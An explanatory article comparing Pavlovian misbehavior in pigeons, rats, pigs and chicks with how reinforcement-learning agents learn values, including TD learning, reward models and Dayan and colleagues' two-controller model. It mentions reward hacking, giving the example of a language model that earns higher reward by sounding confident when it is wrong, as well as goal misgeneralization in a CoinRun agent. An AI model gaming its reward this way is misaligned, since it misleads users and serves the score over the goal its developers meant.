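# Pavlovian misbehavior and learned value functions in AI agents

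## Cues, rewards and learned values

Pigeons that have learned that a lit key signals grain approach and peck the key, and most keep pecking even when an experimenter makes every peck cancel the grain. Psychologists call this persistence negative automaintenance. It raises the question of whether a program that learns from reward will ever keep responding to a cue that predicts reward when the response prevents the reward.

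Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It took much of its vocabulary from the study of animal learning, and some of its algorithms also serve as models of conditioning in dogs and rabbits. The two fields do not always use their shared terms in the same way, so a few need defining.

### Two kinds of learning

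In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome that comes whatever the animal does. For example, a dog that repeatedly hears a bell before getting meat starts to salivate at the bell. In instrumental learning, the animal learns which actions bring about an outcome, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) attribute the difference roughly to contingency, which is how reward actually depends on what the learner does.

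A simple contingency can be described by the probability of reward if the animal responds and the probability if it does not. The two are equal in Pavlov's procedure, and the first is higher in ordinary lever training. In an omission schedule, which the pigeons faced, responding to the cue cancels the reward, so the probability of grain is zero if the pigeon pecks and one if it does not.

Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning are procedures, and an animal in either one may well be learning in both ways. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, argue that instrumental training can never exclude Pavlovian learning. A rat always presses its lever in the presence of some stimulus, such as the sight of the lever or the feel of the bar, and that stimulus precedes food as reliably as the press does. An omission schedule can show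 Pavlovian learning without help from instrumental reward, but they see no way to design an experiment that shows instrumental learning without help from Pavlovian pairings. Similarly, training a program to earn points by walking through a red door pairs both the action and the color red with points.

Computer scientists often treat Pavlovian learning as prediction and instrumental learning as the choice of actions. Dayan and colleagues call this assumption "convenient, though fictive". Experimenters can detect an animal's prediction only through its responses, such as a dog salivating when it expects meat or a pigeon approaching and pecking when it expects grain. Evolution supplied these responses along with the capacity to predict. A standard learning program makes predictions but has no such responses.

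Some engineers now borrow from Pavlovian conditioning. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes a dictionary of conditioning terms and their counterparts in artificial agents, and *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes agents with a separate Pavlovian module. The module learns from radio cues how promising a situation is, independently of the actions available there, while an ordinary instrumental learner distinguishes among the actions. As training continues, the value of the situation increasingly shapes behavior. Because the Pavlovian module is a deliberate addition to the usual design, these agents are a poor guide to how ordinary agents behave.

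### Rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called the reward after each step, and training aims to maximize the total reward over time. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. A value function is a learned estimate of the future reward expected from a state (a situation the agent can be in) or from an action taken there. A state's value can differ from its immediate reward. For example, a chess position that earns no points now may have a high value because it usually leads to a win.

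Most value functions learn by some version of one rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × error

The error is the reward received minus the reward the old estimate predicted. If a light precedes one unit of grain, its value starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.2, then after one trial the light's value is 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. After a second it is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36, and after a third 0.488. The increases get smaller because the error shrinks as the estimate approaches 1. If no grain comes on the fourth trial, the error is negative and the value falls to about 0.39. If grain comes on four trials in five, the estimate eventually fluctuates around 0.8.

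This version waits for the grain itself. Temporal-difference learning goes further and lets one prediction learn from the next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the value of the present state, s′ is the next state, r is the reward received between the two, α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. Suppose a tone comes just before a light whose value is already 0.5. No food arrives between the tone and the light, so r is 0. With γ set to 1 and α to 0.2, the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the tone's value rises from 0 to 0.1. Over many episodes, the rule passes value back from the reward to the cue before it, then to the cue before that.

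Pavlov's laboratory had found something similar in dogs. His assistant trained a dog to salivate to a metronome that signaled food, then showed it a black square followed by the metronome but no food. The dog salivated at the square within ten trials. Value learned this way is usually fragile in both animals and the algorithm, because the metronome gradually loses its own value when no food follows it, and can then no longer give value to the square.

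A program with a large task cannot store a separate value for every state, so it computes values from features of what it observes, and each update spreads the error over the features present at the time. If a tone and a light always come together before one unit of grain, and both start at zero with the same learning rate, each ends with a value of 0.5. Their sum predicts the grain perfectly, so no error remains to show whether the grain depends on the tone, the light or both. If the agent has already learned to predict the grain in full from the tone alone, a light added later gains almost no value, an effect psychologists call blocking. A proxy is a feature that accompanied reward in training but that the reward does not depend on. How much value it gains depends on which other features were present and what the agent had already learned.

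Many agents have an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function used to train it. When things turn out better than the critic predicted, the update makes the actor's last action more likely in that state, and when they turn out worse, less likely. After training, engineers can run the actor without the critic, in which case the critic's errors affect behavior only through how they shaped the policy during training. Other agents have no separate actor and choose by comparing the learned values of the available actions, so errors in those values can affect behavior directly.

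In training language models the reward itself often comes from a learned network. This reward model is a network trained on human or other judgments whose score then serves as reward for another model. Typically a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers then fit the network to a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the judge prefers answer i to answer j depends on the two scores:

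P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 3 and 2, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same chance, so a raw score doesn't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy, and recommends checking it on comparisons not used in training and on the behavior it leads to.

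Reward models and value functions are easy to confuse because both are learned and both assign a number to a situation, but their errors are corrected differently. A value function predicts reward, so its predictions can be checked against the reward the agent receives. A reward model's score is itself the reward used in training, so further training against the same reward model will not reveal that a score is wrong. The correction has to come from outside, for instance from fresh human judgments.

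### When a high value becomes misbehavior

An agent shows Pavlovian misbehavior in the full sense only if it keeps acting on the high value it has assigned to a cue even as it loses reward. Assigning the cue a high value, or acting on that value, is not enough to show that a program is behaving like the pigeon.

A cue's high value need not be an error. If a pigeon on an omission schedule holds back from pecking on eight trials out of ten, grain follows the light on 80% of trials, so the light's correct value is 0.8. Pecking has a value of zero and waiting has a value of one. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent chooses by comparing these two action values. In the equations of Dayan and colleagues, the light's value enters both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so however high it is, it does not push the agent towards pecking.

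Acting on a cue's value is also often sensible. Animals will learn to press a lever that only switches on a light previously paired with food, and people work for money because of what it can buy. In actor-critic agents, the critic uses learned value in a similar way when reward comes late, giving credit to an action that leads to a promising state long before the final reward. A pigeon that pecks at a lit key also loses no grain if the grain comes regardless.

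Pavlovian misbehavior is a response to a reward-predicting cue that reduces the agent's reward and continues while the agent keeps experiencing the loss. The response must last more than a few trials, because an agent that learned to peck when pecking was rewarded needs time to unlearn it. At a learning rate of 0.2, an action value of 1 falls to about 0.11 after ten unrewarded attempts, so some unrewarded pecks are just part of unlearning. The agent must also be able to learn from the loss. A program whose weights no longer update can repeat a reward-losing action forever, but this isn't evidence that it resists correction, because nothing is correcting it.

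The pigeons seem to pass this stricter test. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared trials on which pecking cancelled the grain with trials on which pecking made no difference. The birds were sensitive to the negative contingency, although it did not stop them pecking. Birds that had failed to learn the rule would not have shown this sensitivity.

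Two better-known failures of trained agents superficially resemble Pavlovian misbehavior. One is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy after a distribution shift, a change between the situations it was trained in and those it now meets. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure as one in which the agent keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal. It reports that an agent trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far end of the level runs to the end and typically ignores a coin placed in the middle. The agent loses reward, but in conditions its training never covered, and such a test does not show what would happen if the agent went on learning from the missed coins. The pigeons' misbehavior does not require such a shift,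 since Lewon and Domjan note that some pigeons faced the omission rule from their very first pairing of light and grain and began pecking anyway.

Reward hacking is the opposite problem, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person labeling answers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and a language model trained on such labels could then raise its score by sounding confident. This leaves users worse off but earns the model more reward. The pigeon's behavior is so odd from the standpoint of reinforcement learning because it loses the pigeon grain, which is its own reward.

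There are three competing views of the analogy, though each could be right about different systems. The first, which follows from the work of Dayan and colleagues, is that misbehavior like the pigeon's requires a second controller with built-in responses, so an agent without one should not show it. The second, broader view is that any trained agent, even one without a second controller, may come to value something that merely accompanied reward, and may then pursue it at the expense of the reward. The third, which conflicts with both, is that such errors are temporary, because an agent that keeps receiving feedback will correct its misleading values.

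## What happens when animals lose food by approaching its signal

In the 1960s, psychologists usually began training pigeons to peck a key for grain by shaping, which meant rewarding movements that came closer and closer to a peck. Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, tested whether they could skip this step. They lit the key briefly and then gave the pigeon grain, whatever it had done. According to Lewon and Domjan, 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, and most made their first peck between trials 20 and 40. Psychologists now call this procedure autoshaping.

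Brown and Jenkins looked at how soon birds first pecked under different arrangements of light and grain. The first peck is the most informative because accidental reward cannot explain it. Once grain has followed a peck, it may reward pecking even though the peck did not produce it. Pecking developed reliably when the light came before the grain, but not when the grain came first or when light and grain came separately.

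Other animals behave similarly, but what they do depends on the reward and the cue. In an experiment by Peterson and colleagues, described by Lewon and Domjan, a lit lever slid into a rat's chamber for 15 seconds and food followed. The rats came to lick and gnaw the lever. Rats that got rewarding brain stimulation instead of food mostly sniffed and pawed it. Cleland and Davey found that rats approached a light that signaled food but went to the food cup when the signal was a clicker.

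Sign-tracking is approach to the cue, and goal-tracking is approach to the place where the food will arrive. A goal-tracking rat is already in the right place when the food comes, while a sign-tracking rat may be somewhere else. A light and a clicker can both predict food but differ in how much they interfere with getting it, so a cue's value alone doesn't determine how the animal will respond.

### When pecking cancels the grain

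Pecking in an autoshaping experiment takes effort but doesn't lose the pigeon any food. Under an omission schedule, an animal that responds to the signal loses the food for that trial. Sheffield had devised this schedule to test whether accidental reward could explain conditioned salivation in dogs, and withheld food whenever the dog salivated at the signal. One dog, Vicki, continued to salivate over the course of 800 trials on this schedule.

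Williams and Williams tested the schedule on pigeons in 1969. They lit a key for six seconds and then gave the bird grain, but a peck at the key turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. Ten birds were under this rule from the first pairing of light and grain. All ten began to peck and nine kept pecking, though Lewon and Domjan note that the birds varied considerably. Other pigeons had first pecked when grain still followed a peck. The omission rule reduced their pecking only slightly, and they continued for more than 1,000 trials.

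Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) point out in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that only one pigeon, labeled P19, collected more than 90% of the available grain. Each of the others therefore lost at least a tenth of the grain, though it could have gotten all of it by doing nothing.

Schwartz and Williams compared trials with a red key, where a peck lost the bird food, to trials with a white key, where a peck had no effect. They matched the frequency of grain on white trials to what the same bird had obtained on red trials. Without the match, a pigeon might have pecked less at red just because grain followed red less often. With it, the two colors predicted grain about equally well and differed only in the effect of a peck. According to a summary by the Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behavior analysts, all eight birds pecked more at the white key. When the experimenters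 swapped the rules, all eight switched within a session.

Pigeons can learn to avoid a particular peck that loses them food, but they find it hard to stop pecking altogether. Williams and Williams gave some birds a second lit key that they could peck without losing food, and pigeons that had been unable to stop pecking the first key moved their pecks to the second. The experimenters swapped the roles of the two keys several times, so a simple preference for one key is an unlikely explanation. Schwartz and Williams found something similar in a task where pigeons earned grain only by spacing out their responses. After 45 sessions of 50 trials, the birds were still failing on more than 90% of trials. The experimenters then lit a second key on which pecks had no effect. Three pigeons pecked it and went on to collect 75% of the possible grain.

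An omission schedule also helps to explain why pecking neither stops nor takes over completely. Whenever the pigeon holds back, grain follows the light, and the bird learns again that the light predicts grain. If it pecked on every trial, grain would never follow the light, and the light would lose its value. The trials on which the bird waits therefore renew the attraction that makes it peck and lose food on other trials. Dayan and colleagues stress that the peck itself never earns anything.

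### Animals that mastered a task and then got worse

Unlike the pigeons on an omission schedule, the animals in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) learned a good habit before losing it. Keller and Marian Breland ran a business that trained animals for zoos, fairs, department stores and television commercials, and by then they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They expected reward to be enough to teach an animal almost any simple act, but their paper lists cases in which it was not.

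One was a raccoon that had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box. It quickly learned to pick up a single coin, but once the box was there it had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and getting its food. It had much more trouble with two coins, spending seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing increased although it earned no food, and the Brelands gave up on the exhibit.

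The pigs showed the clearest decline. Each pig carried large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" several feet away, usually four or five coins for one reward. It worked eagerly and fast at first, but slowed down over weeks or months. On the way to the bank it would repeatedly drop the coin, root at it with its snout, pick it up and toss it in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not get enough to eat in a day. The trainers wondered whether it was just not hungry enough, but when they made it much hungrier, the rooting got stronger. The same thing happened with pig after pig.

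In one exhibit, chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide so that it rolled out to a spectator. About a fifth of them began to grab the capsules instead, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor. This brought no food, but some of these chickens pulled in more than half of their capsules. In another exhibit, chickens pulled a loop that swung a small baseball bat, and earned food if the ball reached the back fence. When the trainers removed the cage that had kept the birds off the field, the birds chased the ball all over the field, although chasing had never earned them anything.

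The Brelands called this pattern instinctive drift. After enough repetition, learned behavior drifts towards whatever the species does naturally to get food. Pigs root, and chickens pound seed pods and insects. The Brelands emphasized instinct and did not discuss Pavlovian learning. Dayan and colleagues later combined the two ideas. On their reading, the pig starts treating the coin as it would food because the coin has come to predict food.

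These cases are weaker evidence than the pigeon experiments. They come from commercial training, without control groups, and the Brelands chose them from a larger number "more or less at random". Several of the animals delayed their food rather than losing it. A pig that rooted a coin for minutes before depositing it still got its reward at the end of the series, so food sometimes followed rooting after a long delay. The Brelands allowed that accidental reward could explain one example, a chicken that scratched at a platform when it only needed to stand there. The capsule chickens are harder to explain this way, because they got no food for a capsule in the cage. But their trouble usually started when the trainers switched from stationary capsules to rolling ones, so the task had changed.

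Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested a comparable conflict in a controlled experiment with 40 hungry chicks, four days old at the start of training, that had already learned to eat from a food cup. The cup sat in a straight runway and moved in the same direction as the chick whenever the chick moved. For half the chicks, it moved twice as far as they did. If such a chick walked 10 centimeters towards the cup, the cup retreated 20, so the gap grew by 10. Walking 10 centimeters away shrank the gap by the same amount, so the chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by approaching but had further to go.

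Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the cup. Hershberger also varied between chicks whether the cup moved alone or together with the whole visible surroundings.

| What moved | Trials successful, cup moving half as far | Trials successful, cup moving twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| Cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| Whole surroundings | 94% | 22% |

The chicks that failed could move quickly and were interested in food. Some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. With the apparatus switched off, all four groups reached the food on at least 96% of trials. Five of the ten chicks in the hardest condition never got past the easiest starting position, 7.6 centimeters from the cup.

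The chicks for which only the cup moved also got worse with practice, somewhat like the pigs. A piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and these chicks first learned to walk to the tape, turn round and eat. As they got better at this, they began to turn too early. Once a chick had turned towards the cup, it chased the cup, which moved away. By the ninth day, this group was doing worse than the group whose entire surroundings moved.

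One chick in the harder condition did learn to get the food. It walked sideways with its head up, apparently watching the glitter tape instead of the cup, and lowered its head to eat only when the tape was straight in front of it. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away like the others, but it soon gave up and went back to walking sideways. It seems to have learned to keep the cup out of sight rather than to resist approaching it.

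Hershberger explained this as a feedback loop rather than a conflict between Pavlovian and instrumental learning. In his account, the chick chooses what it wants to see grow larger, and its legs automatically work to make that happen. When the effect of walking is reversed, the same loop drives the cup further away. This explains why the control chicks did so well, since a cup that retreats half as far as the chick walks still gets closer. It also means that the experiment is not clean evidence for a response to a learned cue. The cup held the food itself, and chicks chasing it sometimes snatched a beakful as it receded, so approach was occasionally rewarded.

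### Does omission training work after all?

Pigeons can almost stop pecking when pecking loses them food, although textbook accounts tend to suggest that they cannot. Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, put 12 pigeons on an omission schedule for 17 to 27 sessions. Before that, some had spent 14 to 16 sessions with a light that was followed by grain whether or not they pecked, some had spent 168 to 237 sessions with it, and some had learned to peck for grain. The omission schedule almost eliminated pecking in all three groups, reducing it to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. From the course of the decline, Sanabria and colleagues estimated that pecking was heading for a rate close to the operant level, which is the rate at which an animal makes a response without any training to do so.

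A rough calculation suggests that this result is far from the usual account. If the rate refers to time with the light on, and the light lasts six seconds, as it did for Williams and Williams, then 1.3 pecks a minute is 0.13 pecks per trial. The average bird therefore loses at most 13% of its grain, and less if several pecks fall in the same trial. That is nearly as good as P19, the only bird that did outstandingly well in the 1969 experiment.

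Omission works well in guinea pigs as well as pigeons. In *Automaintenance in guinea pigs*, Poling and Poling (1978) paired a retractable lever with food, and the guinea pigs reliably touched it. When touching the lever made it retract and cancelled the food, they touched it much less.

The simplest of several defenses of the original finding is that the procedures differed. Lesaint and colleagues note that a peck turned the light off in the 1969 experiments, whereas in 2006 the light stayed on for its full period and grain came only if the bird had not touched the key at all. A pigeon in the later study could therefore peck many times in one trial, which makes the rates hard to compare. It also saw the light stay on after a peck without grain following, which may have reduced the light's value faster, although neither study isolates this effect.

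Lesaint and colleagues prefer another explanation: the two studies happened to use different kinds of pigeon. If some pigeons are mainly sign-trackers and others mainly goal-trackers, as rats are, a group with many sign-trackers will keep pecking, while a group of goal-trackers will stop. With 10 or 12 birds, such a difference between groups could arise by chance. The support for this explanation is thin because it comes from a computer model whose settings the researchers adjusted by hand until it roughly reproduced both sets of results, and they had not tested the birds in either study for this trait.

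A third reply is that counting pecks mixes up two behaviors. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, measured how long each peck held the key down. A pigeon's first pecks were short whatever the procedure. Making reward depend on peck duration changed the frequency of long pecks but not short ones. They proposed that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding behavior and increase simply because food is around, while long pecks depend on their consequences. If they are right, an omission schedule should remove the long pecks and leave many of the short ones. The total count would then fall a long way without reaching zero, and the size of the drop would depend on each bird's initial mix of short and long pecks.

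The last reply is that pecking is too narrow a measure. In *Topographical variations in behavior during autoshaping, automaintenance, and omission training*, Eldridge and Pear (1987) recorded pigeons' movements as well as their pecks. Under omission, the birds pecked less but still approached the key and thrust their heads towards it. On this view, Sanabria and colleagues may be right that pecking nearly disappears, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the birds are no longer attracted to the key.

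This last reply supports a weaker claim than it may seem to. A pigeon that leans towards the key without touching it loses no grain, so it is still attracted to the light but no longer misbehaving, at least in the sense of repeating a response that loses it food. The studies disagree more about how much food pigeons go on losing than about whether they remain drawn to the light, which most of the evidence supports.

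### What rats do instead of pressing

In the recent paper *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, Townsend and Smith made this distinction much easier to see by filming rats as well as counting lever movements. They first gave the rats 12 sessions in which a lever slid out and food followed. They then used two procedures that both reduce lever movements: omission, in which moving the lever cancelled the food, and extinction, in which no food came at all.

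The automatic counts fell in nearly the same way under omission and extinction, but the films showed a large difference. Rats in extinction lost interest in the lever altogether, while many rats under omission kept biting it, sniffing it and staying close to it, but moved it less. This fits the idea that pairings with food sustain the attraction, since food still follows the lever whenever a rat under omission leaves it alone, but never follows it in extinction.

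*Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible cue-directed motivation* (Townsend, Amaya and colleagues, 2023) reports how seven days of omission changed the responses of rats given no drug. Biting and grabbing, the actions most likely to move the lever, decreased, while sniffing and light touches increased. The rats kept sign-tracking, but in gentler ways that mostly still allowed them to get food.

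To find out what controls this adjustment, the researchers blocked receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. Blocking its two main types of receptor had opposite effects at first. Rats with blocked nicotinic receptors were slower to give up vigorous contact with the lever, while rats with blocked muscarinic receptors gave it up faster, with less biting and grabbing and more sniffing.

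Later, the nicotinic group began to turn away from the lever more than the untreated rats did, and to check the food cup more often while the lever was out. The drug had no significant effect on rats that continued their ordinary training, which suggests that it altered the response to the new rule rather than motivation in general. Each experiment used only 18 rats, and the differences in food earned fell just short of statistical significance. The experiments provide better evidence that the form of sign-tracking can change separately from the attraction behind it than they do of how much food a rat loses.

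The rats also differed greatly from one another, though the usual measure exaggerates some of the differences. Researchers often sort rats into sign-trackers, goal-trackers and intermediates by an index based on lever movements and visits to the food cup. When Townsend and Smith watched films of their rats, they found that most of the "intermediates" were sign-trackers. One rat hardly moved the lever and never visited the cup, so it seemed from the automatic record to have learned nothing, but it was sniffing the lever, turning towards it and touching it lightly. Even among rats that engaged vigorously with the lever, the number of presses ranged from none to more than 40 a minute. Townsend and Smith suggest calling a rat a sign-tracker if at least 75% of its behavior is directed at the cue.

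Part of the variation is certainly real. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, describe wide differences in whether rats go to the cue (sign-tracking) or to the site of the reward (goal-tracking). To test whether each behavior depends on still wanting the food, they trained rats with a lever that signaled sugar, then paired the sugar with illness while the lever was absent. Sign-tracking increased afterwards instead of declining. The lever seemed to have acquired a value that no longer depended on the sugar.

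Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020), in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, also made rats averse to the food by pairing it with illness, but found that sign-tracking could be sensitive to the change, depending on the context in which the rats learned the aversion. It would therefore be too strong to say that sign-tracking rats ignore the food's current value.

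### What a machine counterpart would have to match

The ten pigeons that faced the omission rule from the start pecked even though pecking had never earned them grain. An agent that keeps losing reward by repeating an action is therefore a poor match if the action used to earn reward and the agent is still unlearning it. The closest parallel would be an agent that starts to approach a cue even though approaching it has always cancelled the reward.

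The animals' persistence was also partial. Pigeons pecked less when pecking lost them food and moved to a harmless key if they had one, and rats became gentler with the lever. But if a program occasionally takes actions that lose reward, it may only be exploring, since many learning agents sometimes try actions at random. The same problem arises with pigeons, because Sanabria and colleagues estimated that pecking fell almost to the untrained level. A fair test must show that the agent approaches a cue that predicts reward more often than one that does not.

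Individual animals can respond differently to the same schedule, so tests of AI agents should include many agents. P19 did well on a schedule on which other pigeons lost food, and one of Hershberger's chicks found its own way to the cup. Researchers can look for similar differences by training the same program repeatedly from different random starting points and reporting the full distribution of results. An average could hide a few copies that misbehave badly among many that don't misbehave at all.

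The Brelands' pigs first did the job well, then got steadily worse over weeks, although the same act would still have earned the same food. Neither slow learning nor a sudden change in the environment can produce this pattern. To match it, an agent would have to learn to perform well and then, while still learning under the same reward rule, gradually spend more of its time on the object that predicts reward. Matching the omission experiments does not require such a decline.

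## The view that misbehavior needs a second, built-in controller

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives no reason to expect a pigeon to keep pecking a key when every peck loses it grain. According to Dayan and colleagues, the theory explains neither why predicting food should trigger any particular action nor why that action should persist when another one earns more. A standard program treats pecking and waiting alike, so it would learn to wait for grain as easily as to peck for it. Animals and people do not learn to act and to wait for a reward equally easily. Lesaint and colleagues cite work by Guitart-Masip and colleagues in which many people had trouble learning to earn a reward by doing nothing.

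Dayan and colleagues fill both gaps by adding a second controller, which has a fixed response whose strength grows with the predicted reward. Their paper is about animals. Claiming that a machine without such a controller will not misbehave like a pigeon goes beyond the paper, and is true only if nothing else can produce the same behavior.

### Adding a fixed response to a learning agent

The simulated pigeon in the model has two actions. It can withhold its peck (N, for "no-go"), which always brings one unit of grain, or peck (G, for "go"), which never does. It keeps three running estimates, all starting at zero:

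v ← v + η(r − v), after every trial

qN ← qN + η(r − qN), only after trials on which it withheld

qG ← qG + η(r − qG), only after trials on which it pecked

Here r is the grain received, 1 or 0, and η is the learning rate. The Pavlovian estimate, v, is the value of the lit key, which is the average amount of grain that follows the light, whatever the bird did. The other two estimates are instrumental because each tracks what follows one action.

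Without a second controller, the chance of withholding depends only on the difference between the two action values:

p(withhold) = σ(μ(qN − qG))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and μ sets how strongly the bird favors the better action. The light's value cancels out. Dayan and colleagues then multiply the instrumental part by 1 − ω and add ωv to pecking alone, which gives:

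p(withhold) = σ(μ((1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv))

The Pavlovian weight, ω, is the share of control given to the built-in response, from 0 to 1. The term −ωv pushes the bird towards pecking when the light is promising, and nothing the bird learns about the consequences of pecking removes that push.

The effect is visible after one trial with μ = 5 and η = 0.2. All the estimates start at zero, so the bird is equally likely to peck or withhold. If it withholds and gets its grain, v and qN both rise to 0.2. The chance of withholding on the next trial then rises to 65% if ω is 0.2, but falls to 35% if ω is 0.8, even though withholding earned the grain.

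After many trials, qN approaches 1 and qG approaches 0. Grain comes exactly when the bird withholds, so v settles at the fraction of trials on which it does so. The bird's behavior therefore stabilizes where

v = σ(μ((1 − ω) − ωv))

The middle column below gives the solutions for μ = 5. The last column gives the chance of withholding if the light kept its full value of 1.

| Pavlovian weight ω | Chance of withholding once behavior settles | Chance of withholding if v stayed at 1 |
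|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

In Dayan and colleagues' simulations, withholding leveled off near 1 for ω = 0.2 and near 0.4 for ω = 0.8, as the equation predicts.

The gap between the two columns shows how much the lost grain reduces pecking by lowering the light's value. With ω at 0.8, the bird would peck on 95% of trials if the light kept its full value, but once its behavior settles, it pecks on only 62%. Even if the built-in response had complete control, the bird would not peck on about a quarter of trials.

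Some of this pecking comes only from randomness in the agent's choices. As μ grows and choices become more decisive, pecking disappears entirely if ω is one half or less. If ω is above one half, the built-in response outweighs the instrumental one and pecking persists. The fraction of trials on which the agent withholds its peck then settles at (1 − ω)/ω, which is a quarter when ω is 0.8.

The model can fit very different birds. A bird that loses half its grain has an ω of two thirds. The pigeons that Sanabria and colleagues studied lost at most 13% on a rough estimate, which corresponds to an ω of about one third. But the fit is less impressive because a modeler can match any rate of pecking from 1% to 76% by choosing ω after seeing the data. The model also doesn't explain how pecking starts. Its pigeon pecks on half of the trials before it has learned anything, because two untried actions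 are tied, whereas a real pigeon usually needs dozens of pairings of light and grain before its first peck.

Still, the model shows that an agent can misbehave without holding any false beliefs. At ω = 0.8, once learning has settled, the bird correctly values waiting at 1, pecking at 0 and the light at 0.38, yet it loses 62% of its grain. Only a lower ω would reduce this loss. More experience would not, because there is no lasting error left to correct.

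### Two controllers with the same goal

In Dayan and colleagues' account, both controllers value the same things, but the Pavlovian one can produce only a small, rigid set of actions, mostly approach and withdrawal. They reject the natural description of the pigeon, in which one part of it wants grain and another part wants the key. If an animal could press a lever to switch on a light that predicts food, its instrumental controller would make it press the lever. Once the light was on, its Pavlovian controller would make it approach the light.

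They illustrate this with a simulated maze, an 8-by-12 grid with an n-shaped fence and food just inside it. The agent already knows a nearly optimal route to the food from every square, so the simulation involves no learning. A light that used to accompany food then comes on elsewhere in the maze, which adds a tendency to approach the light, weighted by ω.

The agent still heads for the food when ω is small, but goes to the light from almost anywhere when ω is large. At intermediate values, the result depends on where the agent starts. Dayan and colleagues map the squares from which it will probably reach the light before the food, and compare the edge of this region to an event horizon. After reaching the light, the agent would presumably go on to the food, so the usual result is a detour.

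The simulated approach to the light is smarter than a reflex should be, because it takes the best route and accounts for the fence. Real animals can be cruder. Dayan and colleagues mention Köhler's dogs, which had to run around a fence to reach food on the other side. Dogs he released far from the fence ran around it, but dogs he released close to it ran straight at the food and got stuck.

The same idea may explain some human temptation. When a dieter eats a cream bun, economists often explain it as a conflict between long-term and short-term goals. Dayan and colleagues suggest that some such cases are instead Pavlovian approach, which looks short-sighted because it is directed at things within physical reach. On this account, a person might detour toward a bakery on the way to work without any change in what they value. Dayan and colleagues do not claim that this explains all impatience,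 since people also discount the future steeply in abstract choices, where there is nothing to approach.

If the fault lies in ω, it matters whether ω can change. Dayan and colleagues expect ω to start fairly high, because approaching signs of food has served animals well over evolutionary time. They suggest that it might fall as an animal gathers evidence that Pavlovian responses work badly in a particular environment, and they liken the ability to override these responses to willpower. In the simulations, however, ω is fixed.

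A fixed ω also cannot explain the Brelands' pigs, which at first did their task well but later began to root at the coins. In the equation, the advantage of waiting only grows as qN climbs towards 1, so there is no late decline. Dayan and colleagues propose that the decline comes from habit. An animal new to a task plans by thinking through the results of its actions, so it can foresee what it would lose by making a Pavlovian response. With practice, it relies on stored values instead, which may be easier for a Pavlovian response to override. They suggest testing this by disabling the brain regions that support planning or habit. The proposal would explain why practice can make behavior worse, but so far it is a rough addition to the model and does not follow from it.

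### Values attached to things

The two-action model has trouble explaining why pigeons move their pecks to a harmless second key if they have one, which is one of the clearest findings about them. The model adds the value of the whole situation to a single action, "peck". With two keys there are two ways to peck, and the model does not specify which should get the bonus or whether the bonuses should differ.

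Lesaint and colleagues solve this by attaching Pavlovian values to individual things, such as a key or the food hopper, instead of to the whole situation. Their simulated pigeon has two learning systems. One builds a model of the task, including that pecking the key cancels the food, and uses that model to calculate each action's advantage. The other learns a value for each thing the pigeon attends to. The key's value rises when the pigeon goes to it and food follows, and falls when the pigeon pecks it and gets nothing. A weighted sum of the two systems' outputs determines how likely each action is, where ω is again the weight on the Pavlovian system.

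Each trial starts when the key lights up. The pigeon can then go to the key, go to the hopper or keep exploring. At the key, it can peck, which ends the trial without food, or refrain, in which case food arrives. At the hopper, it gets the food whatever it does. The planning system slightly favors the hopper, because it is the shortest route to food, and strongly opposes pecking. The other system favors whatever has the highest value. This is normally the key, because the hopper is always in view and, in the model, things that stay in view between trials lose value.

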